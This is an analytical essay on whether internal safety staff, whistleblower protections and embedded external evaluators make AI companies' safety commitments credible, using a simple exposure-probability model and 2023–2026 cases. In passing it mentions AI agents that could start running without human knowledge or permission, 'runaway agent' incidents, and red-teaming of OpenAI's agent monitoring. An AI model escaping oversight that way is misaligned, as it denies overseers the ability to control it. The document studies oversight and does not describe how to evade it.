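| Securities and Exchange Commission rules | No | Only if investors may have been misled | No |
| New York law | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | No |
| Illinois law | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | If she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | On the same condition | On the same condition, usually after an authority fails to act |
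| British law | Yes | Yes, if the regulator is on the official list for the subject | Only under strict conditions |
| Proposed federal law (not in force) | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | A company promise, mainly for reports of broken rules | No extra legal claim | No promise covering confidential test results |

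## Arguments and models: can internal safety staff make a company's promises credible

Most laws and company policies give little protection to a researcher who wants to warn the public. Executives know this, and it affects how credible their safety promises are. A company may sincerely promise not to release a model before the safeguards are ready, but once the model is finished and a rival is about to launch, keeping the promise could cost a great deal of money. Economists call this a commitment problem. Unless outsiders trust the executives' character, they should believe the promise only if the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

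### The commitment inequality

Safety staff can raise the cost of breaking a promise, because they may notice the breach and tell people outside. In its simplest form, the company keeps its promise if

$$G < d \times s \times L$$

Here $G$ is what the company gains by breaking the promise, and $d$ is the chance that staff notice. $s$ is the chance that those who notice speak up and are believed, and $L$ is what the company loses if that happens, which might include customers, recruits, investors or the goodwill of lawmakers.

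Suppose, using invented figures, that exposure would cost a company $10 billion ($L$), that staff have an 80% chance of noticing a breach ($d$), and that they have a 50% chance of speaking and being believed if they do ($s$). The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $4 billion, so the company would be foolish to break its promise for a gain of $1 billion. If $s$ falls to 0.05, the expected loss is only $400 million, and breaking the promise leaves the company $600 million ahead. The AI model is just as dangerous in both cases, and the public would be just as angry if it found out. With these values of $d$ and $L$, the company has a financial reason to keep its promise only while $s$ is above 12.5%.

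Dissolving a safety team mainly lowers $d$, because fewer people see enough evidence to recognise a breach. Gag clauses lower $s$. Dismissals also lower $s$ among the colleagues who remain, even if the company had a good reason for them. They can lower $d$ too when those dismissed knew best where to look. Because the terms multiply, two changes that look moderate can do a lot of damage together. If a reorganisation halves $d$ to 0.4 and a frightening dismissal halves $s$ to 0.25, the expected loss falls from $4 billion to $1 billion.

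The inequality leaves out several things. Executives act on their own estimates of $d$ and $s$, and may be too confident that staff are loyal. A promise also has to be precise enough for someone to tell whether it was broken. Superalignment's researchers knew that executives were refusing their requests, but OpenAI's 20% pledge was too vague for them to prove a breach. Finally, a company can rewrite a promise publicly instead of breaking it secretly.

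### Exit, voice and loyalty

The people most likely to speak up may also be the most likely to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organisation they work for or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. Managers listen more carefully to a complaint when they know the person could leave.

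One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched, so the railway lost the people who would have complained most. It was publicly owned and could survive without their money, so it had little reason to improve.

A safety team can lose its critics in the same way. If each member $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of speaking about a breach, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is

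$$1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$$

In a hypothetical team of ten, three people each have a 30% chance of speaking up and the other seven each have a 2% chance. The chance that at least one person speaks up is about 70%. If the three outspoken members resign, it falls to about 13%, a much larger loss than the 30% drop in headcount suggests.

The three may well criticise the company when they leave. But they can describe only what they saw before they left, so their criticism does little to expose promises the company breaks later.

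### Whether safety researchers should stay or go

A tester who resigns immediately loses access to new results, which is a good reason to stay. Her replacement may also care less about safety. By staying, she can sometimes persuade executives to change a decision. She can also do useful research, which is why Samuel Marks stays at Anthropic.

On the other hand, a safety team can make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Lawmakers and recruits see respected researchers there and assume they would object to anything reckless. If executives can overrule the researchers in private, the company gains that trust without accepting much restraint. Safety work also makes models more reliable and therefore easier to sell, which may speed up the race that the researchers fear.

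Hirschman noticed a related problem among American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, and could discount their objections because they expected them. A safety researcher who objects to every launch could easily end up in the same position.

He also pointed out that leaving an organisation helps a person less when its product affects everyone. A customer who switches to lorries no longer suffers from late trains, but a researcher who leaves OpenAI over catastrophic risk is still exposed to that risk. She therefore has a reason to keep objecting, from inside or outside the company.

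Wiblin thinks staff should both object loudly inside AI companies and sometimes quit and speak in public. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. One of his examples shows how hard it can be to object from inside. Anthropic had privately promoted a draft federal bill under which the government could halt a company's training runs only through the Commerce Secretary and a single court in Washington. Each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin objects that this secrecy made it very hard for anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, to oppose the bill. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill, but Wiblin did not think the changes would restore the states' power to stop a dangerous model.

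Whether staff should stay or leave probably depends on the job. If only three people see the results of a company's biological tests, each of them has a strong reason to stay. If executives keep refusing a team leader's budget requests, she has a better case for leaving, as long as she gives reasons that others can check. The choice also depends on whether anyone outside the company is ready to act, since a resignation that leads to a regulator's inquiry may be worth much more than one that leads to a week of headlines.

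Staff could also agree in advance on what would make them leave. Suppose twenty researchers tell executives in writing that they will resign if the company releases a model above its own "Critical" threshold without the required safeguards. They could keep watching the company from inside, and executives would know how many researchers they stood to lose by breaking that promise. No group of safety researchers is known to have done this. But OpenAI's staff have shown that a collective threat to leave can be powerful, though their dispute had little to do with a safety promise.

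### The staff revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, about 95% of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had promised them jobs. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

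The staff had a lot of money at stake, because the pending share sale would probably have collapsed if most of the company had moved to Microsoft. But the board had explained very little, many employees liked Altman, and they could reasonably fear that the company was about to fall apart. Comparing employees who were about to sell shares with recent hires who had none to sell would help separate the financial motive from the others, but nearly everyone signed, so the two groups can't have behaved very differently.

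The episode is discouraging for safety promises. The board was the only body that could overrule the chief executive, and the staff used their power against it. They may have been right to do so, but the revolt shows that employees will collectively defend whatever most of them want, which may not be the company's safety commitments. Leaving also carried unusually little risk for them because one employer had offered to hire them all. A safety researcher who resigns alone has far less effect on the company and usually takes a bigger risk.

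### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic published this change itself, so no whistleblower was needed to reveal it. In the inequality, $d$ and $s$ were both effectively 1, so the result depended only on whether $G$ was smaller than $L$. Since Anthropic went ahead, it presumably thought that keeping the pledge would hurt it more than openly dropping it.

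Events since then suggest that $L$ was indeed fairly small. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic a few months later because it had a better reputation for safety than OpenAI. The company's valuation more than quadrupled between February and November. Anthropic's growth could have hidden some damage, and a few people may have turned down jobs there because of the change, but there was no obvious penalty. (Mrinank Sharma left two weeks before the new policy took effect. His letter doesn't mention the pledge, so there is little reason to link the two.)

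Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause has some merit. If it would never have paused while its rivals continued, the pledge was misleading, and outsiders are better informed without it. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company's business. A company that drops the pledge once that harm becomes serious gives outsiders good reason to doubt that it will keep other promises that hurt its business.

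Watchful staff may still have helped a little. Breaking a promise secretly would have involved lying, and would probably have caused far more anger if someone had exposed it. That gives a company a reason to change its promises openly, so the public at least finds out.

### The employee letter of July 2026

More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. The Wall Street Journal describes it as a call for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. The signatories spoke up but, as far as anyone has reported, did not threaten to leave.

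Their request would change a different part of the inequality. Staff who speak up threaten a company with a loss, while an agreement that binds every company reduces the gain from cheating. A developer that delays a launch loses much less if its rivals have to wait too. The letter's signatories seem to have recognised that pressure inside one company could not make its rivals wait.

By mid-September, Altman and Dario Amodei had both endorsed the idea of pacing. The letter may have helped by showing executives how many of their own staff wanted it. But after the letter came METR's report on the Hugging Face attack in late August and Coxon's resignation on 8 September, which the Journal places before the endorsements. It would be rash to give the letter most of the credit, particularly since the two executives gave up very little by agreeing with the idea.

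### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's decisions to stop work are stronger evidence because the company gave something up. In July 2026 it withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing after noticing problems with it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, said the system was well loved and that withdrawing it had slowed the company's own work. OpenAI described the problems publicly only afterwards, so it acted before outsiders could press it about them. This is the best example of the company restraining itself because of what its own staff had seen, although it gave up fairly little, since no customers were waiting for the model.

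The next two pauses followed public failures. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that OpenAI paused the training of new models in late September after a series of incidents with runaway agents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI set that condition itself and would decide when it had met it.

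Employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack, but the executives paused training only after the failure had become public and caused a real loss. On this evidence, executives respond more readily to staff warnings when they expect outsiders to hear about the problem, or when they would give up little by acting.

### Evaluators inside the companies

If employees are afraid to speak, a company could invite outsiders who have less to lose. In October 2026, six employees of METR began working inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators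 and the company understand about its systems.

OpenAI had already tried something smaller from 21 July to 11 August, when one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested its system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two could read OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

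In November, OpenAI agreed to a first phase of longer assessments. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The agreements differ most in what the evaluators may tell the public.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can publish | Their own assessments, without prior approval | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report | Two reports |
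| What the company can remove | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Whether evaluators can discuss the removals | Yes | Not independently | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |
| Reported by | CNA, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* | The Straits Times | thezvi |

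These terms are mostly better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post about it.

#### What METR could not publish

METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from the summer pilot, according to The Wall Street Journal. Because the evaluators could not discuss the redactions independently, the public cannot judge how important the missing findings are.

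Anthropic also made heavy redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to disclose that it had made redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

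Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the limited categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have come under separate terms, so the October announcement may not cover everything METR publishes about Anthropic.

Even with the redactions, readers are better off than if they had only Anthropic's word. They have to trust METR's judgement, but METR doesn't profit from Anthropic's next launch, and it can publish conclusions that companies may not like. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that AI agents inside companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission.

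#### Whether evaluators can replace internal dissent

An outside evaluator has no unvested shares or career at the company to lose by criticising it, so she is more likely than an employee to speak and, being independent, more likely to be believed. But she may be less likely to notice a problem, because she arrives late and won't know which decisions caused arguments unless employees tell her. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that staff sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, but also warn that employees may censor themselves.

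We can add evaluators to the earlier example. If they have a chance $e$ of exposing a breach, independently of whether staff do, the chance that someone exposes it is

$$1-(1-ds)(1-e)$$

When staff are frightened, $d$ is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.05. If evaluators have a 30% chance of exposing the breach on their own, the total chance is about 33%, and the expected loss rises from $400 million to about $3.3 billion, which is enough to protect the promise. But if the evaluators rely on tips that employees no longer dare to give, $e$ might be only 5%. The expected loss is then about $880 million, less than the $1 billion the company gains by breaking the promise. (These figures are invented as well.) Evaluators can therefore make up for some of the staff's silence, but only if they have enough access to find problems without the staff's help.

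OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 do not go that far. Thezvi notes that the evaluators have no access to Slack, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour than OpenAI accepted. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The assessments could still find serious technical problems.

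Altman had publicly promised employee-level access in September. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said that during his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni noticed the gap between the promise and the negotiations because he worked at OpenAI, and the public heard about it from him after he had lost his job.

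Insiders and evaluators also prompt each other to act. Tomek Korbak argued inside OpenAI for giving METR more access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Coxon called the resulting report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned from Anthropic days later.

Some evaluators have interests of their own. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine, and METR appears to meet that standard. Accenture is a more awkward choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Goodfire will help OpenAI's own researchers improve training. thezvi cites a report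 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

Even an evaluator with no commercial ties depends on the company for access, so if it wants to keep that access, it has some reason to be tactful about its findings. UA.News reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank cannot send inspectors away because it dislikes their findings, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and OpenAI can decline to renew its agreements.

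A law could remove that weakness by giving evaluators a right of entry. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, describes an approach that lets companies design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. California's SB 53 is an early version of this approach, and the report concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.
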